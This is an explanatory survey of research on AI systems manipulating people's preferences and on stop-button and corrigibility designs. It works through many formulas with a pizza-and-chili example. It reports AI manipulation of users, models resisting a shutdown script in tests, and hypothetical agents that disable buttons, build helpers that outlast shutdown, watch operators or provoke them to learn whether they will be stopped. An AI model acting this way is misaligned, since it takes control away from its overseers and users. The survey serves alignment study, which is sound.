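score(a) = the reward under do(action = a, W = the want she would have had under the default action)

Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for serving Ana pizza when she wants pizza, 6 for serving her chili when she wants chili, and nothing for serving the wrong dish. Chili earns less because its ingredients cost more. Tonight Ana leans towards chili. By default, the assistant says nothing about food, which would leave her wanting chili.

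| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Serve chili | 6 | 6 |
| Serve pizza without discussion | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade her, then serve pizza | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary assistant persuades her to want pizza, while the path-specific assistant serves chili because it gets no credit for changing what she wants. If a friend had already talked her into pizza, she would want pizza under the default action too, and the path-specific assistant would serve it and earn 10 points. Unlike an assistant under Harms's penalty, it loses no points when her wants change.

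Farquhar and colleagues show the same behaviour in a small simulated world. An agent can take a long path to a melting ice cream for 1 point, or push a person into a river and take the short path for 10 points. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. The path-specific agent doesn't plan to use people, but it will take advantage of its own mistakes. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path.

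The main weakness is that an AI can still change people's preferences as a side effect. In a second simulation, neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user and earned a point for each click, and users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. If Ana likes pizza more each time she eats a good one, an assistant that serves her favourite dish will narrow her tastes without aiming to. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the delicate variable also be "stable", meaning that actions which don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. They say stability is hard to prove.

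In practice, designers also need a causal model of the person and a default action. Experiments can't identify the path-specific effects over more than a single time step, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide what to treat as delicate, and Byrnes's objection applies here too. If the designers of a tutor treated the student's beliefs as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for teaching her anything.

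### Penalising the shift itself

If side effects are the problem, a designer can penalise changes in preferences whether or not the AI aimed at them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this for systems that choose what people see online. Their recommender maximises the expected value of

r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ natural)

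where r(u) is how engaging the items the user chose would be to someone with preferences u. The three terms use the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed "naturally". The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count. For the natural preferences, the researchers use what would have happened with a recommender that shows items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

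They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They built the simulation so that users with certain preferences made more predictable choices, which gave a recommender an incentive to push users towards those preferences. The table gives total engagement for recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
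|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best by the preferences its users ended up with and worst by the preferences they started with. The penalty raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, since the penalised recommender was maximising that sum, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%. Encouragingly, the method worked nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52, when the recommender trained on a model of the users learned from their past choices. Real people's preferences are likely to change in more complicated ways, and the penalty applies to any shift the designers haven't listed as safe, including good ones.

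Two years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examined the problem more generally. Its model adds a variable θ to the usual states and actions. θ represents the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. Under the paper's definition, an AI influences a person if the possible trajectories of θ have different probabilities than they would under the null policy.

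The researchers compared eight objectives that an AI might have when people's preferences change. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing +100. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one.

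| Objective | Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Converts Bob if the AI plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final | Those they have at the end | Converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial | Those they had at the start | Locks in early views; makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | Those they would have had under the null policy | Still makes Derek a poet |
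| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if they develop as under the null policy | Often permits only the null policy |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose them; can still change them |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only the null policy |

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, requires the person to do at least as well as under the null policy by the standards of every θ they could reach. Among the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one θ without becoming worse by those of another. An AI could then influence people only in ways that none of their possible selves would regret, compared with the AI doing nothing. In the example of Bob, the only policy that qualifies is to do nothing.

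The requirement can be too weak for Ana, because what it lets an AI do to people depends heavily on how badly off they would be without the AI. Suppose that she gets no dinner under the null policy, and that she scores the dish she prefers 2, the other dish 1 and no dinner 0. The persuader always gets her to eat pizza, which scores 2 for a pizza-loving Ana and 1 for a chili-loving Ana, so both prefer it to no dinner. No other policy can do better for one without doing worse for the other. The persuader therefore meets the requirement, unless Ana's scores also count the persuasion itself as a harm.

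Carroll and colleagues also point out that the numbers can stay the same if we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise, which Bob hates at first and later loves. Yet many people would approve of this influence. Any formula that uses only those numbers gives the same result in both cases, so a designer has to add a judgement about which influences are acceptable.

### Whether serving people's intentions wears them down

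An AI that scores well when people get what they intend may be able to score well more easily by changing their intentions. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this would happen by design, even if the AI didn't seek power. Human intentions come partly from biology, society and, increasingly, AI systems. An AI that recommends actions can gradually remove options from consideration until one choice is almost certain, which makes the person easy to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues add that evolution has given people no reliable defence, because they can still feel in control when they no longer are.

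They propose making the preservation of agency a separate goal, with its own penalty for any loss, so that the AI can't make up for lost agency by satisfying more intentions. Their formal definition of an agency-preserving interaction depends on whether the person remains able to control their future, which can't be determined from the person's present or long-term intentions. They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to make this assessment, because people won't be able to predict the effects of what very capable AIs do. In their simulations, AI agents that could affect people's values changed those values drastically, even when the agents' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

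The argument is convincing for an AI scored on people's current or final intentions, the objectives that led to Bob's conversion. It is weaker for an AI scored on people's initial intentions, since changing their minds wouldn't by itself raise its score. The remedy also relies heavily on the AI's judgement. If Ana says she is happy with her narrowed tastes but the AI calculates that she has lost agency, its calculation overrides her view.

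### Letting people judge

Most people can recognise manipulation without a definition. Byrnes suggests that we choose between the words "counsel" and "manipulation" partly by whether an interaction seems good or bad. An AI could learn to predict these judgements and avoid whatever people would call manipulative. The judgement has to come before the interaction, because someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards.

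Several commenters found this good enough. One would tell an obedient AI not to do anything he would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for him to decide. Another would require explicit consent before an AI changed anyone's preferences, but not before it changed their predictions. These rules would catch Ana's persuader on the first evening, if it reported honestly. But people can consent to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them, so consent in advance doesn't prove that the influence was counsel.

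Byrnes worries that an AI that also pursues some particular outcome could, over years, shift human judgement and culture until people approved of what they would once have rejected. Another commenter made a related point about a single user. An AI that has the goal of producing pink ponies, and must avoid anything the user would call manipulation, will search for methods that work on him and that he doesn't object to, though someone who heard about those methods beforehand might well call them manipulative.

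### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how people judge such interactions with deployed AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, and two of its four authors were at Anthropic. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might wrongly believe the forest is scrubland, adopt the AI's view of what matters, or send an AI-written comment that misstates their position.

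The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as the AI confirming a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

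The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted to romantic partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements.

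Users' ratings cast doubt on the idea of letting people judge. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included expressions of regret. Byrnes had warned against using ratings given after the fact, as these were. But AI companies use human ratings in training, and an AI that learns from them could learn to cause these distortions.

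Sharma and colleagues checked this with a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, which were designed to invite disempowering answers. The share of disempowering answers changed little, so this model wasn't pushing Claude towards them or guarding against them.

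The study shows that these conversations occur, how common they are by its ratings, and that users often like them, but not how much Claude changed anyone. A user who came to believe in a conspiracy might have found encouragement elsewhere, and one who sent a regrettable message might have written a worse one alone. To measure Claude's effect, we would need to know what the same people would have believed and done without the conversation, or with a different answer. We also don't know how users would have rated a less flattering reply. Disempowerment potential in the rated sample rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June, soon after Anthropic released new models, but we can't tell whether the new models caused the rise. The people giving feedback may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss their troubles.

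The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because they depend on users showing signs of harm in the same conversation. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. Ana's persuader would be even harder to detect, since its transcripts would show a satisfied customer ordering pizza.

A randomised trial would get closer to the counterfactual. Researchers could record what people believe and want, randomly assign them to different versions of an assistant or to none, and ask them again months later. Sharma and colleagues recommend such trials, along with interviews and studies that follow the same user through many conversations.

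## Rewarding an AI for what would happen under either human wish

A path-specific objective scores each action as if the person still wanted what she would have wanted by default, so an AI gains nothing by changing her mind. tailcalled's *Stop button* (2021) also fixes what people want before scoring an action, but it does this twice, with opposite wishes, and adds the two scores. An AI can then score well only if different human wishes would lead to different outcomes.

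The proposal covers one decision, whether an AI keeps running. Almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to stay on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. Adding a reward for shutting down doesn't fix this. Suppose Ana's cooking assistant has a stop button and expects a reward of 0.9 for tonight's dinner. If shutting down when the button is pressed earns 0.5, the assistant does better by keeping her away from the button. If it earns 1, the assistant does better by pressing the button itself or provoking her into pressing it. Only a reward of exactly 0.9 would leave it neutral, and that figure would change through the evening as its expectations about dinner changed.

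In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out requirements for a better goal. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists them: the AI should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise do its normal job. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves theorems that help explain why these requirements are hard to meet.

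Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 managed to keep answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad doubts that this is strong evidence of catastrophic risk. The task was harmless, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Still, an AI would be safer if its willingness to stop didn't depend on how people phrased the instruction.

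### Two simulated wishes

tailcalled's formula is

U = B_s + V_f

B is 1 if something presses the button and the AI then shuts down, say within a minute, and 0 otherwise. V is whatever goal the designers originally gave the AI, even an unsafe one. The subscripts stand for interventions on what people want. B_s is the value of B if people want to stop the AI, and V_f is the value of V if they don't. In the notation we used for Ana, these are B under do(W = stop) and V under do(W = continue).

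To score a plan, the AI runs its model of the world twice. In one run it keeps resetting Ana's wish to the value "stop", and in the other to "continue". The table gives illustrative scores for the cooking assistant, where V ranges from 0 (no dinner) to 1 (a perfect dinner).

| Plan | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button usable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Disable the button | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
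| Press the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Talk Ana out of pressing the button | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.84 |
| Build a helper that the button does not stop | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Watch Ana closely and press the button for her | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.88 |

If the assistant leaves the button alone, B_s is 0.95 because Ana might trip on her way to it. V_f is 0.90, partly because her cat steps on the button about one evening in fifty. Disabling the button would prevent the cat from interrupting dinner, but this would add only 0.02 to V_f and take 0.95 from B_s. Ana won't interrupt dinner in the second run, because there she never wants to press the button. If the assistant pressed the button itself, it would guarantee a shutdown in the first run but ruin dinner in the second. Trying to talk Ana out of pressing it would not help, because both runs fix what she wants.

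The formula is closely related to influence. Suppose V were simply 1 if the assistant kept running and 0 if it stopped. Then V_f would be 1 − P(stop | do(W = continue)), and

U = 1 + [P(stop | do(W = stop)) − P(stop | do(W = continue))]

The part in square brackets is Ana's influence over whether the assistant stops, measured by varying what she wants. So this AI would maximise her influence. When there is a real task, V also rewards doing it well.

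The assistant's choice depends on the relative sizes of the two rewards. If a perfect dinner were worth 100 points instead of 1, leaving the button usable would score 0.95 + 90 = 90.95 and disabling it would score 0 + 92 = 92, so the assistant would disable the button because of the cat. One commenter raised this problem of false alarms, and tailcalled agreed that a designer would have to balance the two terms according to how bad each kind of error would be.

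### Flaws tailcalled admitted

The two highest scores in the table belong to plans that nobody intended. The helper scores 1.87 because it finishes dinner even if the cat stops the assistant. When Ana really wants everything to stop, the assistant shuts down but the helper keeps cooking, and B counts only the assistant's shutdown. In tailcalled's more alarming example, both terms of the formula are high even though the AI's drones go on to kill everyone and turn the world into paperclips after it shuts down. An AI could also arrange to restart after shutting down.

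tailcalled suggested subtracting a third term, I_p, for the AI's impact on the world if something presses the button. If the helper's unauthorised cooking counted as an impact of 0.1, its score would fall to 1.77, below that of leaving the button usable. This depends on having a good measure of impact, and tailcalled said the idea needed more thought.

The plan of watching Ana scores highest because the assistant can press the button more reliably than she can. The assistant would therefore have a reason to monitor her constantly for signs that she wanted to stop it. tailcalled didn't think this was terrible, but would have preferred an AI less focused on its button. For a similar reason, the AI would try to keep people alive, since dead people can't show that they want to stop it. This is mostly good, but in the worst case the AI might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

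The AI also has no incentive to please anyone. It never expects awful actions to make people want to stop it, because whether they want to is already fixed in each run. A paperclip maker can score highly on both terms even if people stop it after it has converted a large part of the world into paperclips, so any concern for their welfare has to be in V.

The intervention covers only the wish to stop the AI, so the AI may still influence other wishes. Suppose people came to trust it so much that they decided to destroy the button. B_s would fall, which gives the AI a reason to argue them out of it. That would be an attempt to change their minds, though most people would welcome it. The formula doesn't protect people from other manipulators either. In another of tailcalled's scenarios, which also scores highly, hostile aliens hack people's brains to make them want to stop the AI, and the AI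 presses the button for them.

Finally, someone has to decide whose wishes count. The formula tailcalled first wrote compares "a human" trying to press the button with nobody trying, so the AI could run only if all of humanity agreed. The formula could instead cover one person or whoever is nearby, but then it might not apply when nobody is nearby.

### Designs that hold something else fixed

Earlier designs tried to make an AI indifferent to its button without mentioning what people want. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. A clever AI would seize the detonator first. Armstrong's solution was to compensate the AI for being blown up, so that it would have no reason to bother. For worlds in which the chosen event happens, the new utility is

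v = u − (expected u if the event happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

where both expectations start from the same history. If shutting down is worth 0.2 to the assistant and dinner is worth 0.9, it receives an extra 0.7 when it shuts down. Armstrong proved that its decisions before the event are then the same whatever the event's probability.

But an AI with this goal has no reason to keep its button working. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found that the compensation can reward sabotage. Suppose the assistant removes its shutdown function, so that a press leads to an outcome worth 0 instead of 0.2. The compensation then rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the assistant loses nothing. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an AI might gain slightly by reusing the button's parts. In tailcalled's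 formula, by contrast, a broken button reduces B_s to zero.

Another approach, giving the pressed and unpressed cases fixed weights regardless of how likely they are, fails in a stranger way. Suppose an AI gives 75% of the weight to futures where the button stays unpressed, then buys a lottery ticket and commits itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the AI behaves as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Arbital calls a button used like this an "outcome pump".

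Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to prevent this by using an intervention. In the version described in Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, an AI with a normal goal U_a and a shutdown goal U_b maximises, up to a constant,

½ E[U_a | do(not pressed)] + ½ E[U_b | do(pressed)]

The intervention fixes whether the button is pressed, regardless of any cause, so a promise to press it after losing the lottery has no effect. Carey and Everitt say this approach gives an AI reasons to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that would resist it, but not to keep people properly informed.

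Taylor describes two problems. The AI acts as if people's attempts to press the button had no connection with whether the button goes down, so anyone with normal beliefs could win money by betting against it. The AI also plans for cases in which people push the button, the button mysteriously fails, and they turn to bombs. The bombs would interfere with U_a, so the AI has an incentive to manipulate people into not using them.

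tailcalled avoids the second problem by intervening on the wish instead of the button. In the run that produces V_f, nobody wants to stop the AI, so nobody reaches for a bomb, provided that "wanting to stop it" covers bombs as well as buttons. Intervening on the wish also makes the AI more responsive. In *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a design much like Taylor's that its author later marked as obsolete, the AI ignores a hand moving towards the button and reacts only once the button is down. tailcalled's AI has a reason to help the hand get there.

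*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, divides the problem between two subagents. One maximises E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations], where u₁ is the normal goal. The other maximises E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations], where u₂ is the shutdown goal. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead, such as doing nothing. Each subagent acts as if the button were certain to end up in the state its own formula assumes, so it will promise the other full control in the opposite case. Until the button's state is settled, the AI can only do things that both subagents consider at least as good as the default. The shutdown subagent would presumably veto a helper that went on cooking after a press. This handles delegation better than tailcalled's formula, because u₂ can cover everything the AI has set in motion, while B covers only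 the AI itself.

The proposal has the same problem with bets, and the two researchers acknowledge others. It gives the AI no reason to avoid killing its operators as a side effect. If doing nothing is the best possible outcome for the shutdown subagent, that subagent will veto everything else. One commenter also expected the button to end up in a high-security vault with no humans nearby, because an accurate reading matters so much to both subagents.

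In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) instead proposes an AI that plans in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. The AI learns how the real world works, then builds a "planning world" in which the stop button does nothing. It finds the best action there and performs it in the real world, where the button works. Because pressing the button has no effect in the planning world, the AI has no direct reason to prevent people from pressing it.

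Holtman applies the same method to a terminal through which people can update an AI's reward function. An ordinary planner that could make ten paperclips in a step might instead type in a new function that gives it 10^10000 points per step. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's agent gains nothing by changing the function, because in its planning world the current function scores every future step.

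Indirect incentives remain. The agent might threaten people to make them help with paperclips, and its threats would work better if it blocked the button first. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal. The simulated people in its planning world, who have no working terminal, may attack the agent, which can distort its real behavior. Taylor's bombs pose much the same problem.

| Design | What it changes | Some remaining problems |
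|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's utility indifference | The AI's utility if the event happens | No reason to keep the button working |
| Taylor's causal version | Whether the button is down | Bad bets; manipulation to prevent other resistance |
| Wentworth and Lorell's subagents | Whether the button is down, differently for each subagent | Bad bets; a default action that may block everything |
| Holtman's counterfactual planning | What the button does in the planning world | Coercion; scrapping the equipment |
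| tailcalled's formula | Whether people want to stop the AI | Helpers; surveillance; a gap between training and reality |

### When people start reacting

tailcalled planned to train an AI on simulated episodes. In some, the simulation would make people try to stop the AI, and training would reward it for shutting down. In the others they would never try, and training would reward it for its normal task. The simulation would need separate models of physics and of people, so that the designers could replace the people and leave the rest alone.

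Nate Soares questioned this under tailcalled's post. He imagined an AI that starts preparing to kill everyone because V happens to require it. When people notice and want to shut it down, it locks the doors to the button. It reasons that its goal covers only wishes imposed by an intervention, and these people have an ordinary reason for wanting to press the button. tailcalled replied that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. If people already want to press the button, B_s is just whether they succeed, and locking the doors reduces it to zero.

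That is a good defence of the formula, but a trained AI might not follow it. Soares pointed out that an AI trained on these episodes would want to find out early which kind it was in. It could do something terrifying and see how people reacted. If they ran for the button, it should shut down. If they ignored it, nobody was ever going to stop it, and it could continue its task. tailcalled agreed that the AI would have a strong incentive to find out, and suggested that the simulated people could change their minds partway through. Soares replied that if the decisive change usually came within a few years, the AI would resist shutdown in its first days, when people's wishes probably didn't count yet, and accept it twenty years later.

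After several revisions, Soares stated a version that he couldn't break in thirty seconds. The AI assumes that a random process it can't control determines how much people want to stop it over time. It earns B if their desire ever passes a threshold, and V otherwise. Soares thought it worth noting that an AI that believes this sees no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes. tailcalled saw a flaw in this version too. If the process goes on forever, people will almost certainly want to stop the AI eventually, so the AI would press the button at once.

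Soares's deeper objection is that the belief is false. Nothing the AI does in training affects whether people want to stop it, but in reality people who see a frightening machine will want to stop it. A capable AI would notice that the world in training obeyed ordinary physics except for a strange force acting on human brains, and that this force is now gone. It would conclude that training was over. Its goal depends on which way the force pushes people, so without the force it's unclear what the goal requires. The AI might defend itself while waiting for the force to return, or pursue whatever parts of its motives still applied. Because this situation is outside its training distribution, good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour here.

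tailcalled answered that neural networks learn what their data show. If simulated people never reacted to the AI, a network could learn an exception to its general understanding of people. Soares compared this with human evolution, which never rewarded anyone for inventing condoms. It rewarded general problem-solving, and people used that ability to invent them. In the same way, training an AI to do useful work could give it a general habit of working out what is going on, and it might then apply that habit to its operators.

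Neither of them tested a trained system. But Soares's objection becomes more serious as AI improves, because the design works only if the AI never acts on the fairly obvious fact that people react to what it does. Any AI clever enough to need this sort of stop button may also be clever enough to notice this. tailcalled admitted underestimating the problem, but thought the stop button might avoid it, because an AI that people turn against should shut down before it has seen much evidence that they are reacting to what it does.

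### Planning a meal

In December 2021, tailcalled restated the objection in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* and conceded that it was a strong challenge to using the approach for anything beyond a stop button. The post's example is an AI that plans food for a meetup. The formula now has a term for each possible dish. In each training episode, the designers secretly pick a dish and make the simulated people talk about wanting it, at random times and for random reasons. The AI earns a reward if the simulated people get that dish.

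An AI trained this way would listen carefully to people, because what they say is its only evidence about the secret dish. It would have no reason to change their minds, since it can't change which dish the designers picked. tailcalled describes the AI as looking for a "True Inner Preference" that exists independently of its behaviour.

Real people react to what the AI says instead of talking at random times. If the AI suggests beef chili, somebody may immediately object to eating beef. In training, an objection might follow a suggestion by chance, so the AI could dismiss the first one as a coincidence. But if this happens by chance after one suggestion in ten, it would happen five times in a row only once in 100,000 times. An AI that decided after five in a row that people were reacting to it would lose almost no reward in training, so training would do little to discourage this. With real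 people, it might reach that conclusion during its first conversation.

The AI would then have no reason to listen, because it heeded what people said only as evidence about the secret dish. If its own suggestion caused the objection, the objection is not evidence about which dish earns the reward. Each further exchange gives the AI more evidence that people are reacting to it, so the longer the conversation goes on, the less it resembles the AI's training.

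With a stop button, the AI needs only one piece of information, and it can shut down at the first sign that someone wants it to, even if they later change their mind. Continuous control is much harder. If Ana can answer yes or no at each of ten points in a conversation, there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and twenty points give more than a million. Training would have to cover every sequence, though very few would resemble what real people do. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal raised a similar problem, arguing that controlling an AI in detail would require exponentially many subagents with vetoes, so one of them would almost always object.

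tailcalled considered scoring the AI by its worst result across all the counterfactuals, but expected the worst cases to be extreme and unhelpful. Making the simulated people more realistic would mean letting them react to the AI, which would give it back some control over what they want. tailcalled also thought of letting people react in training while preventing the AI from taking those reactions into account when it improved its policy. Training of this kind can go round in circles or make the policy worse, and tailcalled didn't see how to prove much about it.

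### Keeping the reactions realistic

Later, tailcalled proposed combining interventions with ordinary conditions. Let S be the condition that people really do want to stop the AI, for whatever reason, and F the condition that they don't. For either condition C,

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C]

and the AI maximises

U = Control(S) + Control(F)

On an S evening, Ana wants to stop the assistant, perhaps because it has set fire to a pan. E[B_s | S] measures whether she succeeds, and E[V_f | S] measures how well dinner would go if she changed her mind. On an F evening, she is content to let the assistant continue. E[B_s | F] measures whether she could stop it if she wanted to, and E[V_f | F] measures how well dinner goes if she doesn't. With the earlier scores, leaving the button usable earns 0.95 + 0.90 in each condition, for a total of 3.70. Disabling it earns 0 + 0.92 in each, for a total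 of 1.84.

In this version, Ana's wishes have their usual causes, including the assistant's behaviour, so evenings in training can look like real ones. The interventions then make a much smaller change. The assistant also can't improve its score just by making one condition more likely, because the formula gives both the same weight however rare either is.

However, it can change what each condition implies. tailcalled considered an AI that publicly seizes its stop button and starts mass-producing paperclips. Normally people would want to stop it, and it would soon find out whether the intervention had changed their minds. But the formula also covers the case where people don't want to stop it. tailcalled could think of few situations in which people would watch this and not mind, and the best suggestion was that a black hole was swallowing the Earth. That would be terrible for V, so the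 AI would avoid seizing the button. tailcalled didn't consider this a sane reason for doing the right thing and wanted a principled fix.

The same reasoning can also lead the assistant to act recklessly. Suppose V measures how well Ana's household is doing, and is normally 0.5. The assistant could stake her savings on a bet with a 1% chance of winning, where V would be 1 after a win and 0.3 after a loss. Ana would want to stop the assistant if it lost and would be content if it won. Without the bet, the two V terms add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. With the bet, they add up to 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, because F now contains only the evenings when the assistant wins. The assistant would therefore take the bet, even though V would average only about 0.31. Because the V terms are conditioned on Ana's real reactions, her contentment acts as an outcome pump, much like the button in the lottery example.

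## Power as sensitivity to a person's values: a formula and its failure

tailcalled's formula works best when people want to control only one thing, such as whether an AI keeps running. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of power that covers anything a person might want. It belongs to a research programme of his own, which he presented in *CAST* (2024). The name stands for "corrigibility as singular target", and the idea is to make corrigibility an AI's only goal.

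Earlier designs usually added corrigibility to some other goal, such as cooking dinner. Harms thinks such mixtures are unstable, because almost any other goal gives an AI reasons to resist correction. An AI whose only goal was corrigibility would cook dinner only because its principal asked it to. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), he describes corrigible agents as working robustly "to keep their human principal driving the situation".

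Corrigibility takes more than obedience, and it isn't the same as being good. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives short stories that could teach a language model the difference. In one, a corrigible AI finds the fridge open, closes it and tells its principal. The principal can still warm the food if they wanted it warm, but nobody could rescue spoiled food. In another, the principal tells an AI to throw out everything in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. That AI isn't corrigible, because it was pursuing something other than its principal's power. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust isn't corrigible either. Harms accepts that this makes a corrigible AI extremely vulnerable to misuse.

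### How the formula measures power

In Harms's sense, people have power when their values shape the world through their actions. His example is a queen, Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. On average, her dinner is worth 44.5 to her. If someone with randomly drawn tastes had placed the order, each dish would have been equally likely, and dinner would have been worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3 = 13.3 to her. Her power over dinner is the difference, about 31. If her servants never made mistakes, her power would be about 57.

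The general formula averages this difference over many values that a person might have:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

- x is the situation, including how the AI behaves.
- v is the set of values by which we judge the outcome, and v′ is a second set. We draw both independently from a fixed distribution, Q.
- d is the outcome if the person's action comes from v, while everything else that reveals her values, such as her facial expression, comes from v′.
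- d′ is the outcome if her action and everything else come from v′.
- E means that we average over all the draws, including any slips and accidents.

For Ana, let M(w, s) be the meal an assistant serves when it detects that she wants w and hears her request s. If her requests always express her values, the formula becomes

power = E[v(M(v′, v))] − E[v(M(v′, v′))]

The two terms differ only in the request. The mind-reader ignores requests, so the terms are equal and Ana's power is zero, even though she always gets what she wants. Harms intended this result. Alice would also be powerless if her servants read her body language and ignored her orders.

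A commenter asked why an AI wouldn't make people order whatever was easiest to provide. Suppose an assistant pressures Ana into saying "pizza" no matter what she wants. Her request and her meal are then pizza in both terms of the formula, so the difference is zero. The pressure removes her power because her values no longer affect her request.

Harms could have drawn v and v′ from the values Ana is likely to have, rather than from the fixed distribution Q. Suppose that she wants chili on a fraction p of evenings, and that the meal she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. With the obedient assistant, the first term is 1 and the second is the chance that two draws agree, p² + (1 − p)², so her power is 2p(1 − p). If she wants chili on one evening in a hundred, her power is about 0.02, even though she could have chili whenever she asked. If she were equally likely to want either meal, it would be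 0.5. An AI could therefore multiply its score by about 25 by making her tastes random, which Harms called "a really bad idea". Because Q is fixed, changing what Ana wants doesn't change the score. There are infinitely many possible value systems, so Q can't weight them all equally, and it gives more weight to simpler ones. Harms admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

But a formula with a fixed Q, like the earlier measures of influence, gives the persuader the same score as the obedient assistant. Harms therefore added his null-policy penalty, which multiplies the gain in power by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as the person's values shift. Because he multiplied, he didn't have to decide how much power would make up for a given change in values.

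Harms then applied the measure to the stop button. An AI that expects Ana to want it off doesn't switch itself off early, because it would then be unable to respond if she wanted something else. It helps her express herself, waits, and shuts down when she says so. The results are worse with many rounds. If the AI averages Ana's power over all times, an order she gives on Monday still counts after she has changed her mind. The AI might also refuse to shut down on Tuesday because, under Q, Ana might want anything on Wednesday. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present, but left the details open.

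### The assistant that ruins dinner

In November 2025, Harms announced that the formula was critically flawed. An AI could score highly by making the world terrible.

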